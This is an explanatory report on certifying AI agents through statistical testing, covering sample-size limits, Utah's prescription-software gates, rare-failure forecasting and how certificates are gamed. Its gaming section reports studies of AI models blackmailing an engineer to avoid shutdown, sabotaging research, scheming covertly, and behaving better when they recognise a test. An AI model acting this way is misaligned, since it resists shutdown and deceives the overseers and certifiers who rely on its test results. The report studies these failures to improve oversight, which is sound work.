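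A run of 250 cases without a failure therefore puts the limit at 1.2%, and 3,000 without a failure puts it at 0.1%. Drug-safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups. If only 50 of the 250 cases involve patients over 75, the limit for those patients is about 6%.

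The 95% means that an agent worse than the limit would have less than a 5% chance of a clean run. The share of agents with clean runs that are better than the limit may be higher or lower than 95%, because it also depends on how common such agents were among all those tested.

### A gate of 250 cases and another of 1,000

One of Utah's agreements, with a company called Legion whose software renews psychiatric prescriptions, sets numerical pass marks. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a doctor must review the first 250 requests before any prescription goes to the pharmacy, and must agree with the software more than 98% of the time. Reviewers check the next 1,000 requests after the prescriptions have gone to the pharmacy, and agreement must be above 99%. After that, the company moves to monthly random samples.

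Five disagreements in 250 would be exactly 98% agreement, so the software can have at most four. In the next 1,000, it can have at most nine. When a test includes some failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is the rate at which that many failures or fewer would occur only 5% of the time.

| Gate | Disagreements allowed | Upper limit with none | Upper limit with the most allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
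| First 250 cases | 4 | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| Next 1,000 cases | 9 | 0.3% | 1.6% |

So software that only just passes the first gate could still disagree with doctors in about one case in 28. The next table shows how often software with a given true rate of disagreement would pass.

| True rate of disagreement | Passes the first gate | Passes the second gate | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% | 96% |
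| 1% | 89% | 46% | 41% |
| 2% | 44% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 3% | 13% | almost never | almost never |

Software that disagrees 3% of the time has a 13% chance of passing the first gate. It would almost certainly fail the second, but by then about 30 disputed decisions would have taken effect. Software that disagrees exactly 1% of the time fails the second gate more than half the time, so a developer who wants to be confident of passing needs a true disagreement rate of about 0.5%.

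These gates are sensible for common errors but nearly useless for rare ones. A harm that occurs once in 10,000 cases has an 88% chance of not appearing in any of the 1,250 cases (0.9999 to the power of 1,250). Showing that its rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases without the harm. If the software then handled 100,000 renewals, the harm would affect about ten patients.

### Setting the pass mark

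Any pass mark lets through some bad agents and fails some good ones. Suppose a good agent makes errors in 1% of cases and a bad one in 3%, and the test has 250 cases.

| Errors allowed | Good agent wrongly failed | Bad agent passed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46% | 2% |
| 4 | 11% | 13% |
| 6 | 1% | 38% |

The only way to make both mistakes less likely at once is to run more cases. With 1,000 cases and 18 errors allowed, the chance of each falls to about 1%.

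Failing a good agent can do harm, so a strict pass mark is not necessarily the safe choice. Kalra and Paddock make this point about driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. Passing a dangerous car puts people at risk, but so does wrongly failing a safe one, because people then rely on human drivers for longer.

The best mark depends on the cost of each mistake and on the base rate. If 80% of candidates are good, the average cost per candidate is:

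0.8 × (chance of failing a good agent) × (cost of doing so) + 0.2 × (chance of passing a bad agent) × (cost of doing so)

If passing a bad agent is as harmful as failing a good one, allowing six errors is the least harmful of the three options in the table. If it is five times as harmful, allowing four is the least harmful, and if it is 20 times as harmful, allowing two is.

Different harms therefore need different pass marks. Legion's software must send a patient to a human clinician if it detects pregnancy or suicidality. Missing a suicidal patient is far worse than sending a patient to a clinician unnecessarily, but both errors lower a single agreement rate by the same amount. The certifier could allow several unnecessary referrals but no missed emergencies.

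Allowing no errors is demanding, though. To show that a harm happens in fewer than one in 1,000 cases, a certifier needs 3,000 trials without it. An agent that causes the harm in one in 10,000 cases, a tenth of that limit, would still fail the test 26% of the time.

### What the formula assumes

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the test cases are a random sample of real use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a program's reliability depends on where it is used. The same operating system, for example, can be much more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to convert a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for a different one. So if an agent has no failures on one clinic's patients, the rule gives no upper limit on its failure rate at a clinic whose patients are older and take more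 drugs.

The cases also have to be independent. Suppose the 250 requests come from 50 patients, five each, and the results for the same patient have a correlation of 0.5. The usual correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3, so the test is equivalent to about 83 independent cases. If the agent has no failures, the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 1.2% to 3.6%. Running 25 scripted scenarios ten times each creates the same problem, and it is probably worse.

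Finally, the limit depends on how many failures the checkers notice. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends that readers who see a claim that a drug had "no serious adverse effects" ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If the doctors checking an agent's renewals catch only half of the harmful ones, a clean record of *n* cases gives an upper limit of about 6/*n* on the rate of harmful renewals, twice what it would be if they caught them all.

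### Copies with the same faults

The failure rate is an average, so it doesn't show how failures are spread across the places that use the agent. Suppose 20 clinics each employ a different doctor, and each doctor has a 5% chance of not knowing about a particular drug interaction. On average, one clinic has this gap, and it is practically impossible for all 20 to have it. If all 20 clinics instead use copies of one agent that has a 5% chance of the same gap, there is a 95% chance that no clinic has it and a 5% chance that every clinic does.

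Both situations have the same average, but a regulator might reasonably accept the first and not the second. One advantage of copies is that a failure found at one clinic can lead to a correction at all of them.

Adding a second, different AI model to check the first helps less than one might hope. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Combining the programs improved reliability, but much less than if they had failed independently. This is partly because teams make similar mistakes and partly because some inputs are hard for everyone.

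Suppose 10% of cases are hard, and an agent and its checker each get 10% of the hard cases wrong and none of the easy ones. Each then has an overall error rate of 1%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in one case in 10,000. But because both fail only on hard cases, they are both wrong in one case in 1,000 (10% × 10% × 10%), even though neither influences the other.

### Succeeding on every attempt

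An agent may handle the same request correctly one day and wrongly the next. The measure pass^*k* is the chance that an agent succeeds on all *k* attempts at the same task. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses this measure alongside the average success rate.

Suppose two agents each succeed on 90% of attempts. The first has a 90% chance on every task, so its chance of succeeding eight times in a row on a given task (pass^8) is 0.9⁸, or 43%. The second always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth, so its pass^8 averages 90% across tasks. The second agent is easier to certify because the certifier can find the tasks it fails and exclude them from the scope.

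The certifier can estimate pass^*k* from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in eight of ten runs, both runs succeed in 28 of the 45 possible pairs, so its estimated pass^2 is 62%.

Some benchmarks count a task as solved if *any* of several attempts succeeds. With five attempts, an agent that succeeds half the time scores 97% on that measure, but its pass^5, the chance that all five attempts succeed, is only 3%. Counting the best attempt makes sense for code if a programmer can pick the version that works, but not for a refund that the agent pays only once.

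Repeated trials can also reveal dangerous behaviour that a single trial misses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 plainly harmful requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of them. For Phi-4, the figure rose from 1% to 27%. These are fairly small models, and few users would ask the same thing 10,000 times, but a large service gets similar requests from many people.

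### The limit on testing for rare failures

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini note that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for this kind of reliability. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at the same time, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

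Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day in use, and a tester can run ten inputs a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. A prescription agent seems to fit, since a developer can run thousands of simulated cases at once. But Butler and Finelli add that someone also has to decide whether each answer was correct. If a doctor needs five minutes per case, checking 30,000 cases would take 2,500 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work.

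Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They consider someone who had no prior opinion about a program and has watched it run for a time *t*₀ without failing. Under their assumptions, that person should put the chance of it running for a further time *t* without failing at *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). By the same rule, an agent that has handled 1,250 cases without failing has a 50% chance of handling the next 1,250 without failing, but only a 9% chance of handling the next 12,500.

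Finding and fixing faults helps, but with diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini describe a military-style command and control system whose total test time after 40 failures was 22 times the average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and they see no way to gain confidence in a fix except another long run without failures.

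Kalra and Paddock did the same kind of calculation for driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years.

That calculation assumes that nobody dies during the test. If driverless cars were 20% safer than human drivers, the same fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take roughly 500 years, to have an 80% chance of showing it.

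Less serious outcomes are much easier to test. About 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that the injury rate was no worse than the human one. Large differences are also easier to detect than small ones, so Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles could provide good evidence about injuries. Even with no deaths, those miles would be only about a fifth of the 275 million needed to show that the death rate was no worse than the human one.

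For many agents this limit hardly matters. If the worst a refund agent can do is lose $100, a shop may be satisfied with an error rate below one in 1,000, and 3,000 cases without an error would show that. The limit matters when a single error can kill someone or when the agent handles millions of cases.

### Releasing in stages and limiting the damage

Kalra and Paddock accept that some uncertainty will remain when the cars go into use. They recommend pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. Utah's two gates are an example of this approach, since most of the reviewed cases are real renewals that have already gone ahead.

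The 3/*n* rule gives a rough guide to how fast a release should grow. If an agent has handled *n* cases without a failure and its true failure rate is at the upper limit, it will cause about three failures in the next *n* cases (*n* × 3/*n*). Seven such stages, each doubling the total, would take the record from 250 clean cases to 32,000. If each stage were ten times the size of the record so far, the expected number of failures at the limit would be 30.

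Staged release therefore limits how much harm happens before anyone notices the failures. Some harm can still happen, and three failures may be far too many if each is a death. Staged release works only if someone checks the outcomes at every stage and can stop the release.

A certifier can also look at how the developer built the agent, but Littlewood and Strigini find that this adds less to the test results than people expect. If a developer's last five products all met the standard, someone who started with no opinion about the developer's methods should put the chance that the sixth will meet it at (5 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 86%. Even that is probably too high, because the calculation assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones.

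Official standards handle this problem differently. Littlewood and Strigini describe aviation guidance that sets no numerical failure rate for software and relies on good practice and documentation, which they consider insufficient. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

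The most convincing argument from design is that the complicated part doesn't need such high reliability. British nuclear guidelines at the time did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Plants that needed to be safer had to add separate protection. For an agent, that protection might be a payment system that blocks large refunds or a pharmacy system that rejects any drug outside an approved list.

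The certifier can also reduce the number of cases by testing a known danger directly. Suppose that one request in 100 comes from a pregnant patient, and that the worst error is to renew a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy. If the agent handles 300 varied and realistic pregnancy cases correctly, the upper limit on its error rate in such cases is 1%. Because only one request in 100 involves pregnancy, the upper limit for this error across all requests is one in 10,000. Showing this with ordinary requests would take 30,000 cases. But direct testing works only for dangers that somebody has thought of, and only if the certifier knows how common they are.

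### Forecasting failures that never appeared

Researchers have recently tried to get more information out of each test case. An ordinary test records only whether the model failed, but a model that answers safely may have come close to giving a dangerous answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how close the model came and use this to predict failures in a large release from a small test.

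For each test request, the researchers estimate the probability *p* that the model produces a particular harmful output. They convert *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*. They then plot each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least that high. According to extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, the points should often lie close to a straight line. The researchers extend this line to estimate how likely the worst request in a much larger set is to produce the harmful output.

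Here is a simplified example with invented numbers and only two points on the line. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a 0.01% chance of producing the harmful output, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. The value of −ln *p* has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter with each tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest request in 10,000 has a 0.6% chance and the riskiest in 100,000 has a 2% chance. The trend would indicate this higher risk even though the test would probably have shown no failures.

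Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

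These are good results for such a hard problem, but a tenfold error is large for a certifier. A forecast risk of one in 10,000 could turn out to be one in 1,000, which might be the difference between passing and failing. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which takes less computation to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer. And the test requests came from the same source as the requests the team was forecasting.

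That last condition matters a great deal. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. Their explanation is that a small test can miss a rare kind of input altogether. If one prompt in 100 million gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse, a test of a million prompts will probably include no such prompts, while a release that handles ten billion will include about 100. If results on the common prompts can't be used to predict results on the rare ones, no way of drawing the line will make the forecast accurate.

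Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 and lowered the worst-case risk in two artificial settings: a game in which a model had to keep a password secret, and a grid with rare traps. The idea is promising, but a certifier should check the forecast on kinds of input that the developer didn't use in training.

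Angell and colleagues improve a different step, measuring the risk of a single request. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, sample replies from it, and weight each reply by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the unsafe version. If the unsafe version gives a particular harmful answer one time in five and the original gives it one time in 10,000, each such answer counts as 1/2,000 of a failure. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing and could measure risks of around one in 10,000 with 500 samples.

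They also found that rewording a request can greatly change the chance that a model answers it. Phi-4 had about a five-in-a-trillion chance of answering one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. When another model reworded the request without trying to trick Phi-4, the chance rose to 0.15%. A certifier who tests only one wording of each dangerous request could therefore misjudge the risk by many orders of magnitude.

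The method requires access to the model's weights, which an outside certifier often won't have, and it relies on another AI model to recognise harmful answers. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies and leave longer conversations to future work. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses even rarer outputs, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. It proposes a way to score such estimates that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates, as a certifier would want.

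For now, a certifier can use these forecasts to fail an agent or narrow its scope when the forecast is bad. A good forecast is much weaker evidence, because the inputs that matter most may be missing from the test.

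## How a certificate is gamed, and what prevents it

Sample-size calculations are reliable only if nobody is trying to influence the result. But a useful certificate is worth money. Developers want to pass, certifiers want clients, and a vendor with a bad agent may want a certificate more than a vendor with a good one. A certificate can also become uninformative even when everyone is honest.

### Training for the test

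The clearest AI example comes from Anthropic's work on its own models. In earlier research, models from several developers sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to prevent a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of the obvious fix, which was to train a model on dilemmas much like those in the test.

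Researchers had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They then trained an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on about 10,000 examples in which the AI behaved properly. Its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values lowered the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%.

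A certifier using those three tests would have seen a large improvement, but training on such scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Anthropic also trained its released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way. That model's blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

The researchers got about the same test result by training on a data set one twenty-eighth the size, in which a *user* faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader audit. Two models can therefore have almost the same test score even though one has improved generally and the other has mostly learned the test.

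Keeping the test cases secret would not have solved this, because the training scenarios only had to resemble them, and a developer can often guess what a certifier's cases look like. The test cases have to differ from the training scenarios in kind as well as in wording. Even small changes can matter. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

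Test cases are also hard to keep secret. If an agent runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives every case the agent is given. A certifier should assume that the developer has seen any case it has already used, unless it can run the agent somewhere the developer can't read the logs.

A certifier can check for this kind of preparation by scoring old and fresh cases separately. Suppose an agent gets 98% of 250 old cases right but only 90% of 250 fresh ones. The standard error of the difference is about two percentage points, so an eight-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The certificate should then report the fresh score. Finding no gap is less informative, because fresh cases written by the same method as the old ones share the same weakness.

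Loopholes in the scoring are a related problem. For example, an agent that does nothing can pass many of τ-bench's airline tasks. A developer who trains an agent to maximise such a score may reward inaction without noticing. Before using a set of cases, a certifier can run a few useless agents through it (one that does nothing, one that refuses everything, one that always says yes) and fix any case they pass.

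### Behaving differently under test

An agent may also behave well because it can tell that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for people. Both models and people found tests easier to spot when the AI was carrying out a task than when it was chatting, which makes this a particular problem for certifying agents. These models date from early 2025, and newer ones are probably better at spotting tests.

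There is evidence that recognising a test can change what a model does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a set of rules against deception before it acted. Across 26 kinds of test, its rate of covert misbehaviour fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. The researchers found that this awareness made covert behaviour less likely, and they couldn't rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

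An agent's ability to recognise tests can greatly weaken the evidence from a pass. Suppose an agent recognises 80% of its test cases and always behaves well in those. If it completes 250 cases without a failure, only 50 of them show how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real. By the 3/*n* rule, the upper limit on its failure rate is then 6% instead of 1.2%. If it recognises every case, the test gives no upper limit.

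In practice, nobody knows the 80% figure. A certifier can count how often the agent's written reasoning mentions a test, but the agent may recognise a test without writing that down, so the count is closer to a minimum.

An agent can also mistake a real situation for a test, and then do harm because it thinks nothing is at stake. Claude Mythos 5 attacked real targets during the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise, and often wrongly concluded that they were part of a simulation. So a certifier should be just as worried by an agent that misbehaves only when it believes the situation is fake.

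The best remedy is to test on real requests, or on cases that are hard to tell from them. OpenAI replayed past ChatGPT conversations, and the resulting estimates were a reasonable guide to misbehaviour after release. The nearest equivalent for an agent is probably a shadow run, in which the agent receives live requests and proposes actions but a member of staff decides what to do, so the agent can't hurt anyone.

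In a shadow run, though, the agent never sees the consequences of its proposals, so the run tests the agent's first decision better than its later ones. If the agent's instructions mention a trial, it can tell it is being tested, and the shadow run loses its advantage. The certifier still has to write cases for rare dangers, which are the cases most likely to look like a test.

### Buying the pass

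Some people skip the test altogether. Bertrand, Djankov and colleagues (2006), in *Does Corruption Produce Unsafe Drivers?*, followed 822 men who wanted a driving licence in Delhi. They randomly divided the men into three groups:

- The bonus group would receive 2,000 rupees, about a third of a typical month's pay, for getting a licence within 31 days. The legal minimum was 30.
- The lesson group could take up to 15 free driving lessons.
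- The comparison group simply applied for a licence.

After the men got their licences, the researchers gave them a surprise driving test. It started with questions such as which pedal was the brake, and anyone who couldn't answer them failed without going on the road. Among licence holders, 61% of the comparison group, 69% of the bonus group and 11% of the lesson group failed at this stage.

The gap between 61% and 69% could be due to chance. More importantly, most of the licence holders in the comparison group, who had no special reason to hurry, couldn't operate a car. About 70% of them had never taken the official road test. They had paid 1,127 rupees on average, compared with official fees of 450.

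The extra money went to agents, human middlemen who guide applicants through the licensing office. Only 12% of the people who used an agent took the road test, compared with nearly everyone who didn't. About 35% of those who started by taking the official test failed it, but good drivers failed as often as bad ones, so the honest route was no better at selecting drivers. The researchers suspect that officials failed people arbitrarily to push them towards the agents.

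Being able to drive therefore did little to help anyone get a licence, although the two versions of the study differ on this. The working paper found that the lesson group was not significantly more likely to get a licence than the comparison group. The published version, *Obtaining a Driver's License in India* (2007), reports that both the lesson and bonus groups were more likely to get one. Neither version measured crashes, and some of the men who failed may have learned to drive before driving alone.

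The most useful evidence for a certifier comes from a smaller exercise in which trained actors asked driving-licence agents for help. The agents offered licences at no extra charge to actors who said they had no time to learn to drive. But they were much more likely to turn away actors who had no proof of age or address, and almost none could get around the 30-day wait. Bertrand and colleagues suggest this is because a supervisor can check documents and dates later, but not whether somebody could drive on the day of the test. If so, corruption is most likely to affect requirements that nobody can check afterwards.

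An AI certifier can save the exact version of an agent, the test cases and the complete logs, so a second tester can run the same version again. A driving test can't be repeated exactly. Faking a result becomes much riskier if someone outside the certifier can rerun the agent's test without warning.

### Weak candidates and easy seals

A company can game a certificate without bribing the certifier if the standard is low enough. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) studied TRUSTe, whose privacy seal appeared on sites such as eBay. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a firm on whose advisory board Edelman sat. SiteAdvisor visited websites automatically, gave each sign-up form its own email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed downloads on a separate virtual computer to look for spyware.

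| | Sites with the seal | Untrustworthy | Untrustworthy among sites without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% | 2.5% |

A site with TRUSTe's seal was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as one without it. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for popularity and type of site, and when he compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail. It also grew over time. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 later proved untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006. These figures aren't limited to popular sites. The trend is less certain because Edelman judged the older lists by how the sites behaved years later.

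TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants didn't earn the seal and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both sides could be right. If all the rejected applicants were untrustworthy, then about 17% of all applicants were untrustworthy, and TRUSTe rejected most of them. Its members would still be less trustworthy than the average site because its applicants were so much worse to begin with.

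People can also read a certificate as covering more than it does. TRUSTe certified privacy practices, and a site could send people hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Visitors probably took the seal as a sign of general honesty, even though TRUSTe told them in its terms not to rely on it. TRUSTe's enforcement also looks weak. Edelman found that none of 3,416 complaints since January 2003 had led TRUSTe to require a change at any member site.

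How strict a test has to be depends on who applies. Suppose half of all unsafe agents apply for a voluntary certificate, but only a fifth of safe ones do, because their vendors already have good reputations. If the test passes 90% of the safe applicants, 18% of all safe agents end up certified. If it also passes more than 36% of the unsafe applicants, a larger share of unsafe agents than of safe ones will be certified, and buyers would do better to avoid certified agents.

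BBBOnLine, TRUSTe's rival, evaluated applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local branch of the Better Business Bureau, which had its own rules. Only three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, which is encouraging but not conclusive, because a random group of 287 ordinary sites would include three or fewer untrustworthy ones about 7% of the time. The extra checking also created a backlog, and BBBOnLine later closed the programme to new applicants, so a strict certifier can lose the market to an easier one even if its seal is better.

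Edelman suggests making certifiers liable for their worst errors and publishing the complaints they receive. Publishing complaints takes little effort and would suit AI agents, since buyers could see which certifier's agents cause the most trouble. The published figure needs to be complaints per case handled, because a raw count would be unfair to a certifier whose agents handle more cases.

### Certifiers paid by the people they judge

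TRUSTe earned a fee only when it certified a site, which gave it an incentive to certify sites it should have refused. Such fees don't always produce a bad seal, since BBBOnLine also charged its members and its seal wasn't bad. The best evidence on how to remove this incentive comes from factories in India.

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the regulator. The rules already contained most of the obvious safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to recertify every two years. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could bar auditors who filed false reports.

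These safeguards didn't work. An audit often cost less than taking the measurements would have, so some auditors evidently weren't taking them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a treatment with four parts:

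- Assignment: the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- Payment: the auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central fund. Other plants paid their auditors about 24,000 on average.
- Back-checks: staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- Accuracy pay: in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

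Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked plants under the old system, so they could compare the auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups. The table shows the share of boiler soot and dust readings that fell just below the legal limit, between 75% and 100% of it.

| | Auditors' readings | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

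Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met this limit, while the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Across all the pollutants, about 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut such false reports by about 80% but didn't end them, as the 39% in the table shows.

Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from attracting better auditors. This matters for proposals to solve the problem by accrediting certifiers more carefully.

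Plants in the new system also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other plants. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came mostly from the dirtiest plants. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group contributed to the gap, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

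The penalties explain this pattern fairly well. Plants just over a limit faced closure warnings or utility disconnection less than 10% of the time, while plants at more than ten times a limit faced them more than 70% of the time. So honest reports gave only the worst polluters a reason to clean up. Likewise, an honest certifier for AI agents would change little if nobody acted on a failed test.

Every treated plant got the whole package, so the experiment can't show which parts had an effect. The pollution that auditors reported jumped just when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped, though this comparison over time wasn't randomised. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, auditors given only higher pay would simply keep the extra money, and back-checks alone would leave plants free to choose a lenient auditor.

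3ie (2019), an organisation that funds evaluations, reports that in 2012 Gujarat's regulator approved a version of the reform with random assignment, a fixed fee and rechecks by academic auditors, and put it in place in January 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* also attributes the change to the experiment.

A similar scheme for AI agents would charge every applicant a standard fee, pay it into a common fund, and assign a certifier at random. A second certifier would rerun one test in five. If the first certifier falsified ten results, the second would have an 89% chance of rechecking at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The same principle applies to reviewers inside a pilot, such as the doctors whose agreement decides whether Utah's software advances.

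Accuracy pay and random assignment would both be harder to use for AI agents than for pollution in Gujarat. Two honest people measuring pollution should get roughly the same number, but honest certifiers may disagree about whether an agent's reply was safe. Paying them to agree could then reward guessing what the other will say, so accuracy pay should probably cover only outcomes that both can check in the logs. Random assignment needs a reasonable number of qualified certifiers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and a new field might have only three or four.

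### Paperwork in place of performance

A certifier can still certify the wrong thing even when both it and the client are honest. Hospital accreditation is a good test case because inspectors have examined hospitals' policies, records and procedures for decades, and researchers can compare the results with patient deaths.

In *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*, Lam, Figueroa and colleagues (2018) used data on more than four million older patients to compare hospitals approved by a private accreditor with hospitals inspected by a state agency. Among patients with common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at state-inspected hospitals, a difference that didn't meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. Death rates after common operations were 2.4% in both groups. Readmissions for medical conditions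 were slightly lower at accredited hospitals, but patients there rated their experience slightly worse.

All of these hospitals had passed some kind of inspection, so the study can't show what would happen without any. But it suggests that a patient choosing between two hospitals would learn very little from the accreditor's seal.

Other studies are more favourable. A 2021 review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, found 24 studies of patient outcomes. Fifteen reported benefits, five reported no benefit, and none reported overall harm. However, the comparative studies that found lower mortality covered only two schemes, one American and one Danish. Several of them compared hospitals with high and low compliance with the standards. This is evidence that detailed compliance scores are informative, but those scores can't be seen when a hospital is listed only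 as "accredited".

Results from other countries conflict. In South Korea, deaths within 30 days of admission for a heart attack or stroke fell after hospitals gained accreditation, according to *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* (2020). The study compared the same hospitals before and after accreditation, so better treatment everywhere could account for some of the fall. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* (2024) used a comparison group and found no significant gains in effectiveness, efficiency or safety. Deaths in hospital may even have risen. Sicker patients might have sought out accredited hospitals, but deaths from heart attacks also rose, which makes that explanation less convincing.

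Which body accredits a hospital doesn't seem to make much difference to safety either. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (2026) compared American hospitals accredited by one of two rival bodies with those accredited by the other, and found no significant difference on the vast majority of safety measures.

Accreditation may help a little in some places, but it is a weak guide to whether patients survive. The Korean study hints at a reason. Hospitals that met the standards for patient care itself, such as how staff assess and treat people, had lower death rates than hospitals that didn't, so an inspection probably predicts more when it examines the work rather than the paperwork.

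For almost every requirement, an AI certifier can either check the developer's documents or test what happens in practice. For emergencies, it can ask whether the developer has a written procedure, or it can send the agent a simulated suicidal patient at 3 a.m. and time how long a clinician takes to respond. Documents are useful for finding out who is responsible and which version is running, but they shouldn't count as evidence of safety unless somebody has checked that the procedures they describe work.

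### Which remedies have the best evidence

The table ranks the remedies, starting with the best supported.

| Remedy | Evidence for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, central payment, back-checks and accuracy pay together | A randomised experiment that improved reports and reduced pollution | Factories, not software; nobody knows which parts matter most |
| Testing on real requests | One developer's forecasts, compared with behaviour after release | The developer checked itself; harder for agents than for chatbots |
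| Fresh cases of many kinds | Experiments on AI models in which narrow training fooled narrow tests | Shows the problem more clearly than the cure |
| Surprise retests of certificate holders | Exposed unqualified drivers in Delhi; part of the Gujarat package | No separate test of whether they deter cheating |
| Stricter checks on applicants | The better record of BBBOnLine's members | Few sites, and the difference could be chance |
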